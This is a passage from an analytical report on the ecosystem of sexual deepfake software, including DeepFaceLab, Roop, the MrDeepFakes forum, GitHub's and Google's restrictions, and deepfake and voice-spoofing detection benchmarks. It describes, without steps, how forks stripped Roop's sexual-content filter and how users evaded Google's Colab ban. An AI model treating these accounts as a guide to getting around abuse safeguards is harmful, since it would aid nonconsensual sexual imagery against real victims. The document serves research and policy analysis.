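Most of the site's videos came from two free programs, DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap. Both are hard to use and must be retrained for each pair of faces. The forum's moderators recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target, in varied light and from many angles, and then cleaning them up. The work also requires a powerful graphics processor. DeepFaceLab's maintainer, iperov, warns newcomers on the project's home page that the program has no "make everything ok" button and that they will have to study.

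Members saved each other work by sharing collections of pictures, usually for free. This mostly endangered people whose pictures had already been collected. When members asked for a collection of someone new, only 8 percent of requests produced a link to a file-sharing site. The need for data therefore gave people who were not famous some protection, but not enough. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often in the videos, 14 percent fell far short of the site's own definition of a celebrity.

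Roop weakened that protection. It belongs to a newer group of programs that need very little data, sometimes a single picture, and its developers advertised a face swap in one click. Some forum members were impressed by its results on simple videos, while others complained that it failed when something covered the face or the head turned away.

| Program | Pictures of the target | Skill | How the maintainers treated sexual use |
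|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaceLab | Thousands for a good result | High | Tolerated it, and linked to MrDeepFakes |
| FaceSwap | Thousands for a good result | High | Disowned it, without a technical barrier |
| Roop | One | Low | Built in a filter against sexual output |

DeepFaceLab's maintainers linked several times to MrDeepFakes from the project's page on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers publish code, according to Vice's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’*. Users went to MrDeepFakes for the main guide to the program and for pictures of celebrities. The DeepFaceLab paper on a preprint server also listed the operator of MrDeepFakes as an author. One of the academic authors told Vice that this man had contributed to the project but not to the paper, and that his name had stayed on the list by mistake.

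*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) goes further and says that DeepFaceLab's creators built the site. Its only source for this is a newspaper story, and Vice's more detailed investigation describes collaborators rather than a single team. Han and colleagues found that the maintainer and several of the DeepFaceLab paper's other authors appeared to be active on the forum, some of them as staff.

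Ding and Suresh note that FaceSwap, by contrast, has a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content, but that nothing in the software prevents it. Some abusers responded to the policy by choosing another program instead of giving up. Members of MrDeepFakes recommended DeepFaceLab partly because its developer had "no issues" with sexual uses, while FaceSwap's team would not discuss them. Members also found DeepFaceLab better at handling obstructed faces and less demanding of their computers.

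### Research code on the forum

Han and colleagues extracted 936 GitHub links from the forum's discussions. The links led to 141 repositories, the pages that hold a project's code. The team recorded by hand what each repository's software did, whether it was a fork (a copy developed separately) and whether an academic paper accompanied it. Sixty of the repositories, including forks, belonged to 43 papers, and members had mentioned those 60 more than 400 times. Thirteen of the papers had appeared at CVPR and the other 30 at 21 other venues, including NeurIPS and SIGGRAPH.

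The people who made sexual deepfakes kept up with academic research. Six of the papers dated from 2023, the year of the data collection. They mostly took software from this research. A forum member who could not have followed a CVPR paper could still download the program that came with it, so the decision to publish code probably matters more than the decision to publish the paper.

But the total of 400 overstates how much conference research contributed. Members linked to DeepFaceLab 203 times, and Han and colleagues count it among the research tools, so it seems to account for about half the mentions. DeepFaceLab did not start as research. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository to June 2018, two years before the first version of its paper. The program was already popular with abusers when the paper appeared, so the paper could have influenced only later versions.

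Many of the other papers have little to do with faces. Two of the six from 2023 describe Whisper and WhisperX, which transcribe speech; the WhisperX paper appeared at Interspeech. Another describes a method for editing a picture by dragging points on it. The oldest of the 43 is a graphics paper from 2001 about adjusting the colours of one photograph to match another. That method is useful to anyone who pastes a face into a video, but also to almost everyone else who edits pictures, so no sensible rule about deepfake research would have stopped the paper.

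A link is also weak evidence of use. Members may have posted a repository because it looked interesting, tried the code once and gone back to DeepFaceLab. Han and colleagues could not measure whether any research code improved the videos or increased their number, or what members would have done without it. They could see only public posts in English. The count may also be too low, because a popular program can contain research code that its users never mention.

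Han and colleagues ask researchers to think about how they distribute their work and, where possible, to build in safeguards that discourage abuse. They do not conclude that researchers should keep their findings secret.

### The developers' arguments

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, by Widder, Nafus and colleagues (FAccT 2022), presents interviews with eleven people involved in an unnamed open-source deepfake project. The researchers chose the project because its leaders publicly opposed sexual and deceptive uses. Its members had therefore probably thought about misuse more than most developers of such tools, but they still believed they could do little about it.

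Their main reason was the project's licence, the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run the software for any purpose. Free software advocates call this "Freedom 0" and regard it as fundamental. One leader said of misuse that "we can't do anything about that", and others thought it was too late to change the licence terms.

It was indeed too late to change the licence, since many anonymous contributors would have had to agree. But as Widder and colleagues point out, the leader who complained about the licence had helped to choose it. The licence also restricts the developers less than the members supposed. It lets users alter the program, but the developers can still include a filter or a watermark in their own version, and they don't have to make the next version easier to use.

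Some programmers now write licences that forbid harmful uses. In an essay on Stack Overflow's blog, *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, Widder concedes that the anonymous users of a deepfake program might ignore such terms. Companies are more likely to obey, because their lawyers read licences. He suggests treating misuse as a matter of probability, as security engineers do, and accepting measures that make it less likely even if they can't prevent it.

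Members of the project also valued openness because it lets outsiders check the code. One recalled that somebody had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed face-swapping app. Openness does protect users, but imperfectly. In September 2026, Antipov reported in *Доверие к открытому коду обернулось взломом* that attackers had used a counterfeit component to target cryptocurrency owners who installed Deep-Live-Cam, a popular open-source face-swapping program.

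Inspecting the code does not help against sexual deepfakes. Widder and colleagues distinguish harms that come from how software is built from harms that come from how people use it. Other programmers can find and fix the first kind but usually cannot see the second. However, one project leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were making pornography with his software. He said he tried not to read those details and used the reports to fix bugs.

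A few members thought spreading deepfakes widely would do good by teaching the public not to trust video. That might protect some viewers, but not the women in sexual deepfakes.

Others compared the software to paint or Photoshop and said that responsibility lay with the user. One of DeepFaceLab's developers told Vice much the same: "How people use that tool is not our responsibility." The comparison has some force for a general image editor, but it is harder to apply to DeepFaceLab, whose page sent users for guidance to MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes. Vice had also seen chats in which the same developer solved technical problems for people who were clearly making sexual deepfakes.

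A program's design influences how people use it. One of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed admitted that built-in restrictions could stop many people from making abusive pornography, though not a good programmer. He thought most people who wanted to make it had no interest in how the program worked.

The argument that face-swapping tools would be available anyway is harder to answer. Members said the original code was already in circulation, and that if their project vanished, people would use another. The DeepFaceLab paper similarly argues that suppressing publication would not stop development, and that publishing was a responsibility.

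They are probably right that no single team could have stopped face swapping. But the argument depends on the programs being interchangeable, and the DeepFaceLab team did not believe they were. The academic author who spoke to Vice said that no other face-swapping method could produce stable, high-quality video, and that writing a paper could help make DeepFaceLab better. If both statements are true, the team's work gave abusers something they could not have got elsewhere at the time. Some interviewees also accepted that stopping their work would "delay" the technology. They meant this as a reason not to bother, but a delay of a year or two would have spared some people from abuse.

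The unnamed project's leaders refused to help people make pornography. They banned anyone who asked for advice on it, and several described this as the best means of control they had. Han and colleagues conclude that it does not work as a remedy for abuse, and their data support them. On the MrDeepFakes forum, four out of five questions received an answer, with a median wait of 3.4 hours, and DeepFaceLab's main guide had two million views. Refusing support kept the subject out of the project's own chat rooms, which mattered to its members, but anyone they turned away could get help on the forum.

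### Filters in the code

Roop's developers included a filter meant to censor sexual output. Han and colleagues found links to nine forks of Roop on the forum, and seven of them bypassed the filter. The best known, Rope, also added a graphical interface that made the program easier to use, and a moderator wrote a beginner's guide to it.

The leaders in the study by Widder and colleagues had feared that a filter would lead somebody to make an unfiltered copy, and that users would move to a community without rules. Roop is a fairly good example of this. Removing a filter takes skill, but only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the result.

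Still, seven out of nine is not the filter's failure rate, because members of a forum for sexual deepfakes chose which forks to share and had little reason to share one that blocked what they wanted. Han and colleagues also looked at nine low-data programs whose developers described them as safe for work, and found that members had devised workarounds for three. The filters in the other six may have worked, or members may not have tried very hard to get around them, since unfiltered programs were available from the same forum.

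This evidence would not include the people a filter is most likely to stop. A teenager who tries the original Roop on a classmate's picture and gets a blank result might search for another version or might lose interest, and only those who kept searching would have reached the forum. The chance of deterring some users seems a good enough reason to include a filter, which takes the developers little work, even though the size of the effect is unknown.

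Filters should work better when the software runs on a company's servers, as one of the developers in the interviews noted. Users then never receive the code, so they can't alter it.

### Google's ban on Colab

DeepFaceLab needs so much computing power that many of its users ran it on remote machines. Google's Colab service lets people run programs on Google's machines through a web browser, and the basic version is free. According to The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab*, more training pictures and higher resolution require a larger model, which soon exceeds the memory of an ordinary computer's graphics card. One forum member wrote in 2019 that Colab did in an hour what had taken his own machine a day. Members linked to Colab 92 times and to Paperspace, the next most popular provider, 26 times.

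In May 2022 Google banned training deepfakes on Colab, without announcing the change. According to TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes*, a DeepFaceLab developer noticed when a warning told him that his code might be disallowed. The news reached the general press in early June, in reports such as Business Insider India's *Google bans deepfakes on its machine-learning research product Colab* (2022). TechRadar suspected that Google's reason was practical rather than ethical. The rule applied to people who made parodies or film effects as well as to abusers.

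Within weeks, forum members were reporting interrupted sessions and asking for help. Others soon posted ways around the ban, some simple enough for people who could not program. Later, a few members asked to continue by private message because they worried that Google was reading the forum. By July 2024, some people said that Colab still worked for them, while others reported errors.

Forum members could instead buy a graphics card, which some said they could not afford, or pay a different provider, for which the forum had fewer guides. Han and colleagues therefore judge that policy changes by large platforms do not end the abuse but "significantly increase the cost of deepfake creation", which may deter people with less money or skill.

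That judgement is reasonable, but Han and colleagues describe the evidence as anecdotal. It is mostly complaints and advice from people who stayed on the forum. People the ban discouraged had little reason to return to say so, and there is no count of those who switched to a paid service.

Prices would be better evidence, because a creator who has to pay for computing should charge more or take fewer jobs. Han and colleagues found 58 posts that mentioned a price for a commissioned video, and sellers asked for $87.50 on average. But most negotiations were private, and the team could not tell whether prices had changed over time. Activity on the site did not visibly drop. Public requests for videos had more than tripled since 2021, and uploads had grown too. The ban may have slowed this growth, but demand was rising so quickly that a moderate effect would be hard to see.

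The ban was also aimed at training a model on each new target, a step that newer programs can skip if they work from a single picture. Users of these programs have less reason to borrow a powerful processor for days.

### GitHub's rule and DeepFaceLab

Code hosts had put pressure on deepfake developers before. The project leaders whom Widder and colleagues interviewed said that Google had once removed their project from its search results and that GitHub had hidden it behind a login page. Although the leaders believed they could do nothing about misuse, they responded by writing their public statement against it, and they adopted a code of conduct because GitHub required one before it would lift the restriction.

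GitHub responded to this kind of pressure with a general rule. It published the text in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) on 18 April and invited comments until 20 May. The rule forbids projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of synthetic media for sexual deepfakes or disinformation, as well as projects designed for those purposes. GitHub modelled it on its approach to malware, which allows code that security researchers share for study but not projects used in active attacks.

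The public discussion in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* was mostly hostile. Several people found the rule vague, and one asked what would happen if a tool advertised itself as something else. This is a fair objection, because GitHub's staff said they would consider how a project describes its intended use, so a developer could keep an abusive tool online by giving it a harmless description.

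DeepFaceLab's maintainer joined the discussion to say that his repository faced removal in three days. GitHub replied that it wanted the research to remain public and asked for "a few modifications". Its support staff had told him to remove the links to MrDeepFakes. He protested that they led only to the forum, but members used the forum to order videos and teach one another to make them. He also warned that he would release his next program only to paying customers, which would leave researchers with nothing to train detectors on. That would be a loss for researchers, but it would also keep the program from most abusers, at least for a while.

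Han and colleagues record that GitHub disabled the DeepFaceLab repository in August 2024 for violating its terms. The campaign group NCOSE celebrated the removal in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, saying the code was behind 95 percent of all deepfakes. The figure resembles a claim on DeepFaceLab's own page that Vice had been unable to verify.

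The removal was a limited victory, because the code is public again, on a page with a notice that its owner made it read-only on 13 November 2024. Even a permanent removal would have come late, because according to Ecosyste.ms, the maintainer had last changed the code in October 2023 and other users had made 10,383 forks by July 2024. Users downloaded the main ready-to-run versions from file-sharing services, not from GitHub.

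The links to MrDeepFakes, however, are gone. In 2022 Vice showed that a viewer of a famous fake video of Tom Cruise could reach the site in two clicks, because the video's maker credited DeepFaceLab, whose page linked to it. Removing the second link closed an easy route from harmless fakes to abusive ones. Nobody appears to have measured how many people had used that route, and the effect of closing it is hard to measure now because MrDeepFakes shut down a few months later. Han and colleagues collected their data before GitHub acted, so their data don't cover the change.

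Counting offending projects before and after the wider rule would be a simple way to check its effect. In a letter to GitHub, NCOSE (2024) reported that repositories for "nudification", or undressing people in photographs, had increased by 20 percent between May 2023 and February 2024. A similar count a year later would have been useful, even from a campaign group.

Meanwhile, the tools have changed. Deep-Live-Cam had 96,000 stars on GitHub by September 2026, about twice as many as DeepFaceLab had in July 2024. Stars are bookmarks and don't measure abuse, but they show that interest in open-source face swapping has survived. Abusers no longer need a face-swapping program to make sexual images. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* describes undressing websites that require one photograph and no technical skill, and reports that ten of the leading ones drew more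 than 10 million visits in October 2025.

GitHub also confirmed that its rule would not affect general-purpose image models, after a commenter objected during the consultation that people often used such models, including Stable Diffusion, to make deepfakes. The exclusion is understandable, since most of these models' users do nothing wrong. But in July 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that when the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request.

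## Detection challenges for manipulated faces

Detection researchers assume that fakes will circulate even if the tools for making them are restricted, and they try to write software that recognises the fakes. Some of the first to do this on a large scale had helped build those tools.

### From Face2Face to FaceForensics

In 2018, Rössler and colleagues published FaceForensics, a collection of manipulated videos. The group included several specialists in image forensics and two of the researchers who had created Face2Face, Justus Thies and Matthias Nießner. The group explained that a shortage of examples was holding detection back. Neural networks need many labelled examples, and researchers had mostly made their fakes by hand. A large collection released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2017 had only 23 manipulated videos with a record of what had been changed.

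The team automated the one step in Face2Face that needed a person, so it could produce fakes in bulk. They randomly paired 1,004 YouTube videos, many of newsreaders, and transferred expressions from one face to the other, producing more than 500,000 altered frames. Nießner argued in the Technical University of Munich's *Spotting fake videos with artificial intelligence* (2019) that the methods people use to manipulate video can also expose the manipulation. Face2Face generated the detector's training examples, and its face tracker located the part of the picture for the detector to examine.

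The collection could also help forgers. In a second version, the team applied each person's expressions to their own video, so every fake frame had a genuine counterpart. They used these pairs to train a network that makes forgeries more realistic. They acknowledged that the data would help people build "better detectors, but also better counter-forensics methods", meaning ways to hide the traces of an edit.

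### FaceForensics++ and compression

FaceForensics contained only one kind of fake for detectors to train on. In 2019, Rössler and colleagues built FaceForensics++ by applying four manipulation methods to 1,000 YouTube videos, which produced 1.8 million manipulated images. Two of the methods, Face2Face and the newer NeuralTextures, were reenactment systems, though NeuralTextures changed only the mouth in this dataset. The other two were face swaps. One used an older graphics technique, and the other used a neural network run with FaceSwap, the open-source program that members of MrDeepFakes also used.

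FaceForensics++ saved every video at three levels of quality because social networks compress uploads, and compression destroys many of the small irregularities that reveal a fake. Its best detector was XceptionNet, a general image-recognition network retrained on cropped faces. For comparison, 204 people, mostly computer science students, viewed still images for two, four or six seconds each.

| Share of images classified correctly | No compression | Light compression | Strong compression |
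|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, cropped face | 99.3% | 95.7% | 81.0% |
| XceptionNet, whole frame | 82.0% | 74.8% | 70.5% |
| Hand-designed pixel statistics | 97.6% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| People | 68.7% | 66.6% | 58.7% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2019 the comparison favoured the software. XceptionNet had been trained on fakes made with the same four methods. The students had only a short introduction, and they saw single frames without the movement or sound that often reveals a bad fake.

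The team also set up a public benchmark with a hidden test set. They collected another 1,000 videos, manipulated some of them, resized and compressed them in ways they did not disclose, and picked one difficult frame from each. They kept the answers on their server and let each entrant submit results only once every two weeks, which made it hard to improve a score by trial and error.

On this benchmark, XceptionNet's accuracy fell to 70.1 percent. It still detected 96 percent of the neural face swaps, but it labelled nearly half of the genuine pictures as fake. The manipulation methods were the same as in training, and the drop was caused by different processing and harder pictures.

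### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In September 2019 Facebook, Microsoft, the non-profit Partnership on AI and academics from eight universities, including Nießner's, announced a much larger contest. The organisers offered one million dollars in prizes, half of it for the winner. The contest ran from December to the end of March 2020, and 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

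*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton et al., 2020) points out that the people in FaceForensics++ and several similar collections had never agreed to appear in them. Facebook's engineers did not want to take faces from YouTube, so the company paid 3,426 actors, who consented to having software manipulate their faces. It filmed them in everyday settings without professional lighting or make-up, because a deepfake may target someone who is not famous. Only 960 of the actors appear in the finished dataset, because time and computing power were limited. The dataset contains 128,154 clips, about 104,500 of which are fakes.

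Most of the fakes were neural face swaps of the DeepFaceLab type, because most deepfakes in circulation were made that way. The engineers trained 6,683 models, one for each pair of faces, on more than 800 graphics processors. They also used several other methods, including some that gave poor results, to represent careless forgers.

Entrants trained their detectors on one set of clips, and a public leaderboard ranked the detectors by their results on a second set. The organisers chose the winners using a third, hidden set.

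| Set | Clips | Share that were fake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 84% | Paid actors |
| Leaderboard | 4,000 | 50% | Other paid actors, with one extra method |
| Hidden | 10,000 | 50% | Half further paid actors, half videos from the internet |

To make the hidden set harder, the organisers added filters that entrants had not seen before, such as a dog's face and a crown of flowers. They also put the logos of YouTube channels known for deepfakes on genuine videos, to catch any model that had learned to recognise the channel instead of the fake.

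In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the best model on the leaderboard classified 82.56 percent of the clips correctly. The best result on the hidden set was 65.18 percent, from a model by the engineer Selim Seferbekov that had ranked fourth on the leaderboard. The other four prize-winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent. Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, nevertheless told reporters that the contest was "more of a success than I could have ever hoped for". Engadget reported that he described the winning models as 82 percent accurate, which was the leaderboard figure.

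The models failed on the half of the hidden set that came from the internet. The organisers ranked entries by log loss, a penalty that grows when a model is confidently wrong, so lower scores are better. A model that assigns every video a 50 percent chance of being fake scores about 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.20 on the clips of paid actors but 0.66 on the internet videos, where its probabilities were hardly more useful than a constant 50 percent.

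Dolhansky and colleagues still concluded that a detector trained only on their data could generalise to real deepfakes. They had some grounds for this, since the best models reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.73 on the internet videos. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine video, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models could therefore rank suspicious videos fairly well, which might help an expert decide what to look at first. But if Seferbekov's model had been set to catch nine in ten of the internet fakes, 46 percent of the videos it flagged would have been genuine. On a real platform, where nearly every upload is genuine, that share would be far higher.

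Later contests have continued to test entries on hidden data. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes one with 337 participants, who had 24 hours to process an unlabelled test set. The organisers then ran the leading entries on a second, private set.

### Why detectors fail on new fakes

Researchers train a detector on two sets of frames, one labelled genuine and the other fake. The training software adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. The network can match them using any difference between the sets, and nothing in the procedure favours a difference that all fakes share, if one exists.

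The differences that detectors learn most easily are usually traces of particular programs. A face swap pastes an altered face into an otherwise untouched frame, which can leave a faint border where the sharpness or noise changes. Programs that finish every video in the same way leave the same traces each time. Rössler and colleagues found that all the detectors they tested did worse on NeuralTextures than on the other three methods. They suggested this was because NeuralTextures trains a new model for every manipulation and so leaves more varied traces, while the neural face swap always ends with the same processing steps.

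A detector can fail when a new generator doesn't leave the traces it has learned to find. A text-to-video model, for example, generates the whole scene at once, so there is no pasted face and no border around one. The detector classifies the video as genuine, and may do so with high confidence because it finds no sign of manipulation.

Genuine videos also change, and a detector trained on YouTube videos of newsreaders may mistake the effects of a phone camera, a filter or heavy compression for signs of forgery. This may be why XceptionNet labelled so many genuine pictures as fake on the hidden benchmark.

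Retraining a detector on examples from a new generator helps a lot. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that two video detectors were on average 21 percent less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise. Retraining the detectors on material that included such videos reduced the gap to about 5 percent. But someone first has to notice the new fakes, collect them and label them correctly, while the old detector is still in use.

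Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe an attempt to shorten this delay. Their company, BitMind, runs its detector development through a permanent competition in which some participants earn rewards for supplying new fakes and others for detecting them. They tested successive versions of their detector on videos from generators that were absent from an older version's training data, and the AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.94. The newer versions could have trained on output from those generators, as the design intends, so the result supports frequent retraining but does not show that the detector would recognise a fake from a generator nobody has yet sampled.

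### Tests on deepfakes in circulation

Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. People had flagged the material as possibly fake in 2024, and it came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. The team tested well-known open-source detectors on it, without retraining, and compared the results with those on the academic datasets the detectors' developers had used. AUC fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. The best video detector's AUC dropped from 0.96 to 0.63.

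The best commercial detectors did better, with an accuracy of 78 percent on video and 82 percent on images. The test was hard because people often sent TrueMedia.org files they could not judge themselves. Detectors would presumably do better on an ordinary sample of fakes, many of which are crude, but newsrooms need them mainly for the doubtful cases.

Secret technology may explain less of the gap between free and commercial tools than it seems. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection (2025)* reports that a simple open-source method, which had scored only 63 percent on these images, could reach 81 percent.

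Political deepfakes gave similar results. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media since 2018, mostly in the United States. The best academic detectors had an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. One detector from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, classified every fake video as genuine. Its developers had built it to recognise older kinds of fakes, so the failure reflects how quickly detectors become outdated more than how well they were made.

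Lin and colleagues also tested commercial tools as an ordinary user would, accepting each answer without further checks. Several companies advertise accuracy above 98 percent, but four of the nine image tools scored below 65. Reality Defender did best, with 94 percent. On video, the three available tools scored 77, 75 and 45 percent. Software that labelled every video fake would have scored about 82, because that was the percentage of fakes in the collection. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody would want software that labels everything fake, and the set had so few genuine videos that small changes in how a tool classified them would hardly affect its score. A more useful measure for a voter is the share of fake videos that each tool labelled genuine, which was 11, 17 and 66 percent respectively.

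General-purpose chatbots had some success at the same task. GPT-5 reached an AUC of 0.85 on the videos, higher than any of the specialised detectors. Lin and colleagues suggest that such models benefit from looking things up online. If so, GPT-5 may sometimes have found a fact-check of the video instead of detecting signs of manipulation in it. Looking for a fact-check is sensible, but it works only if somebody has already checked the video.

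The most recent results are the worst for detectors trained on the older datasets. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated 2,420 short, silent videos of people speaking in public, using seven video models released between July 2025 and March 2026. They tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, and found AUCs from 0.44 to 0.70. One detector that had scored 0.94 on a recent collection of face swaps and talking faces scored 0.50 on the new videos, no better than guessing. On videos from the four commercial generators it scored 0.35, so it tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings.

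The detectors tested were trained on 2019 data, so the results do not show how well a company that retrains its detectors every month would do. Many of the videos show fictional people generated from a written description, so they are synthetic media but not deepfakes. However, someone who wants to fake a politician's speech can use the same models, starting from a photograph.

Miyachi and Uys report how their commercial detector performs at a realistic threshold, a figure that is rarely published. On the 2024 videos that Chandra and colleagues collected, it had an AUC of 0.82, slightly above the best commercial result from December 2024. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag only one genuine video in a hundred, it caught 24 percent of the fakes. The company deserves credit for publishing this, especially as the fakes were about two years old when it ran the test.

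### How well people do

Studies of human judges disagree, mainly because they use different material. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection (2026)* reports that people beat every automated detector in its comparison, with an AUC of 0.93. They were almost always right when they called a video fake, but missed 29 percent of the fakes. Shykula and colleagues found that participants recognised only 52.6 percent of the fakes in their newer collection, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 percent in two other recent collections. Participants recognised genuine videos about equally well in all three, so the newer fakes seem to be harder to detect.

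People also seem to have little sense of when a deepfake has fooled them. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together (2026)*, participants correctly judged 79 percent of genuine videos and 72 percent of deepfakes, but were equally confident about both.

Newer generators don't always make more convincing faces. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on portraits from five image generators. Participants judged about 57 percent of single pictures correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a model from 2020, but between 75 and 82 percent when they came from GPT-5, and almost 90 percent when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Images from GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 often looked too polished, which people notice without help. A fraudster could, however, generate twenty portraits and discard the ones that look too polished.

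Short training sessions helped most participants, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly five months later. But human judges also have trouble generalising. Lessons about a specific generator usually worked better than general advice, but people outside an experiment are rarely told which program made a picture. After general advice, accuracy on single Stable Diffusion pictures fell by nearly seven percentage points.

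### What detection did for victims

Nearly all this work aims to protect viewers who might be deceived. Most of the 39 highly cited defence papers that Qiwei and colleagues examined never mention sexual deepfakes, and none designs a defence against them. Qiwei and colleagues started from 965 search results, kept papers from six leading conferences and well-cited work from elsewhere, and read the relevant ones among the 100 most cited. This method favours older papers, because a defence published in 2025 would have had little time to collect citations. The finding therefore reflects what the field has rewarded more than everything it has tried.

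Like labels, detectors can't establish whether the person in a picture agreed to it, because nothing in the pixels shows consent. Software that separates synthetic pictures from authentic ones would flag a synthetic nude that a couple made together for fun, but pass a genuine one that a former partner posted without permission.

Qiwei and colleagues also describe ways detectors could make things worse. A woman whose real intimate pictures have leaked can sometimes protect herself by letting people think they are fake, and a public tool that certifies them as authentic would remove that protection. Abusers might also use detectors to sort real pictures of a target from synthetic ones. Both predictions are plausible, but Qiwei and colleagues do not say how often either happens.

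They propose that platforms keep using detection, but out of public view. Software that spots a probable sexual deepfake would hide the picture until somebody has reviewed it, instead of adding a label. They argue that a platform can restore a harmless picture it hid by mistake, but can't undo the harm of leaving an abusive one online. This seems right, although the mistakes would burden people who post consensual sexual material. It would also require a different detector, one that looks for sexual pictures of real people, whether or not software made them.

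Ordinary detection can still help a victim when someone believes the fake. For example, a teacher whose employer has received a fabricated video needs evidence that will convince a sceptical person it is fabricated. But a tool that is wrong about one doubtful image in five doesn't provide much evidence of that.

### Newsrooms, platforms and courts

Defenders of detection research can fairly reply that it was meant to help more people than victims of sexual abuse. Fraud and political deception also do harm, and the people who deal with them need to know what is real. There is reasonably good evidence that these people use detectors. Journalists and fact-checkers began using TrueMedia.org in April 2024, and the general public began using it that September. Incode, one of the companies in the test by Lin and colleagues, designed its detector mainly for identity checks. By June 2019 about 200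 institutions were using FaceForensics and its successor, according to the Technical University of Munich. By then the AI Foundation, which helped to fund the work, had also made a plug-in that scanned pictures and videos as people browsed the web.

Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, data scientists at IQT Labs who had entered the Facebook contest, planned to build leading entries from it into a checking platform called FakeFinder.

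On the images that Chandra and colleagues collected, the best commercial detector was right 99 percent of the time when it flagged a picture as fake, but it missed 29 percent of the fakes. A newsroom could reasonably use such a detector to decide which pictures to hold back, but it should not publish a picture merely because it passes.

Courts need automation less, since an expert can spend days on a single video. The analysts who labelled the images and videos for Chandra and colleagues worked much as such an expert might, looking for the original recording, checking the source and comparing lip movements with the sound. The team leader rechecked a sample and disagreed with the analysts in fewer than one case in ten. Manual checking works better than the software, but nobody can do it for every upload.

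Platforms need automation, and The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace* reported Schroepfer's statement that Facebook already had a detector in production, separate from the contest. Facebook kept it secret so that forgers could not study it, but this also prevented outsiders from checking how much it caught. According to Fortune (2020), Schroepfer argued that even an imperfect system would deter less skilled people from posting malicious deepfakes and reduce the work of human moderators. Facebook could have tested the claim about deterrence by counting how many people tried again after it blocked an upload.

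In the same remarks, Schroepfer said that deepfakes were "currently not a big issue" for Facebook and that he wanted to be prepared. By then MrDeepFakes had been open for about two years.

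## ASVspoof and the detection of synthetic speech

Speech researchers began to organise against fakes in 2013, four years before anyone used the word "deepfake". They worried mainly that fakes would fool speaker verification software, which companies were starting to use to recognise callers. The software compares a caller's voice with an earlier recording to decide whether both belong to the same person. Spoofing means tricking the software with a recording or an artificial voice. Engineers had known of the danger since at least 1999, when Pellom and Hansen tested how a verifier performed against computer-altered voices.

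Specialists held a session on spoofing at Interspeech in 2013, but they had no good way to compare their defences. Each group used its own data and measures, as Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues explained in *ASVspoof 2015* (2015), and most trained their detectors on the attack they then tried to detect. Wu and his colleagues therefore started ASVspoof, a public contest with shared recordings that has run five times since 2015.

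Some of the organisers also worked on speech synthesis. One of them, Junichi Yamagishi, had helped build artificial voices for people with motor neurone disease. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, thinks Yamagishi and his collaborators probably coined the term "voice cloning" in that work.

### The equal error rate and the first contests

For the 2015 contest, the organisers collected recordings of 106 people and made fakes with ten methods. Some were text-to-speech systems, and others used voice conversion, which changes a recording of one person so that it sounds like another.

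A detector gives each recording a score, and its user chooses a threshold below which a recording counts as fake. A higher threshold catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine recordings. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes and rejects genuine recordings at the same rate. At that threshold, a detector with an EER of 5 percent misses one fake in twenty and rejects one genuine recording in twenty.

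Wu and colleagues also measured the EER of a speaker verifier. It was 0.42 percent when the impostors were people using their own voices, and averaged 29 percent when they used fakes. The most effective fakes raised it to 46 percent. They were made with MaryTTS, a free program that joins fragments of recorded speech, using only 40 recorded utterances from each target.

The organisers gave teams examples of five of the ten methods and kept the other five for the test. Sixteen teams entered, and the winner's average EER was 1.2 percent. The average across all teams was 3.3 percent on the familiar methods and 9.3 percent on the new ones. One team had an EER of 0.003 percent on familiar fakes and 5.2 percent on new ones. MaryTTS was among the new methods, and error rates on its fakes came close to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues pointed out that an average can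 be misleading, because fraudsters are likely to use whichever method works best.

They also warned that the most common attacks might not need synthesis. The 2017 contest was about replay, in which an attacker plays a recording of the real person to the microphone, something anyone with a phone can do.

### Synthesis laboratories supply the attacks

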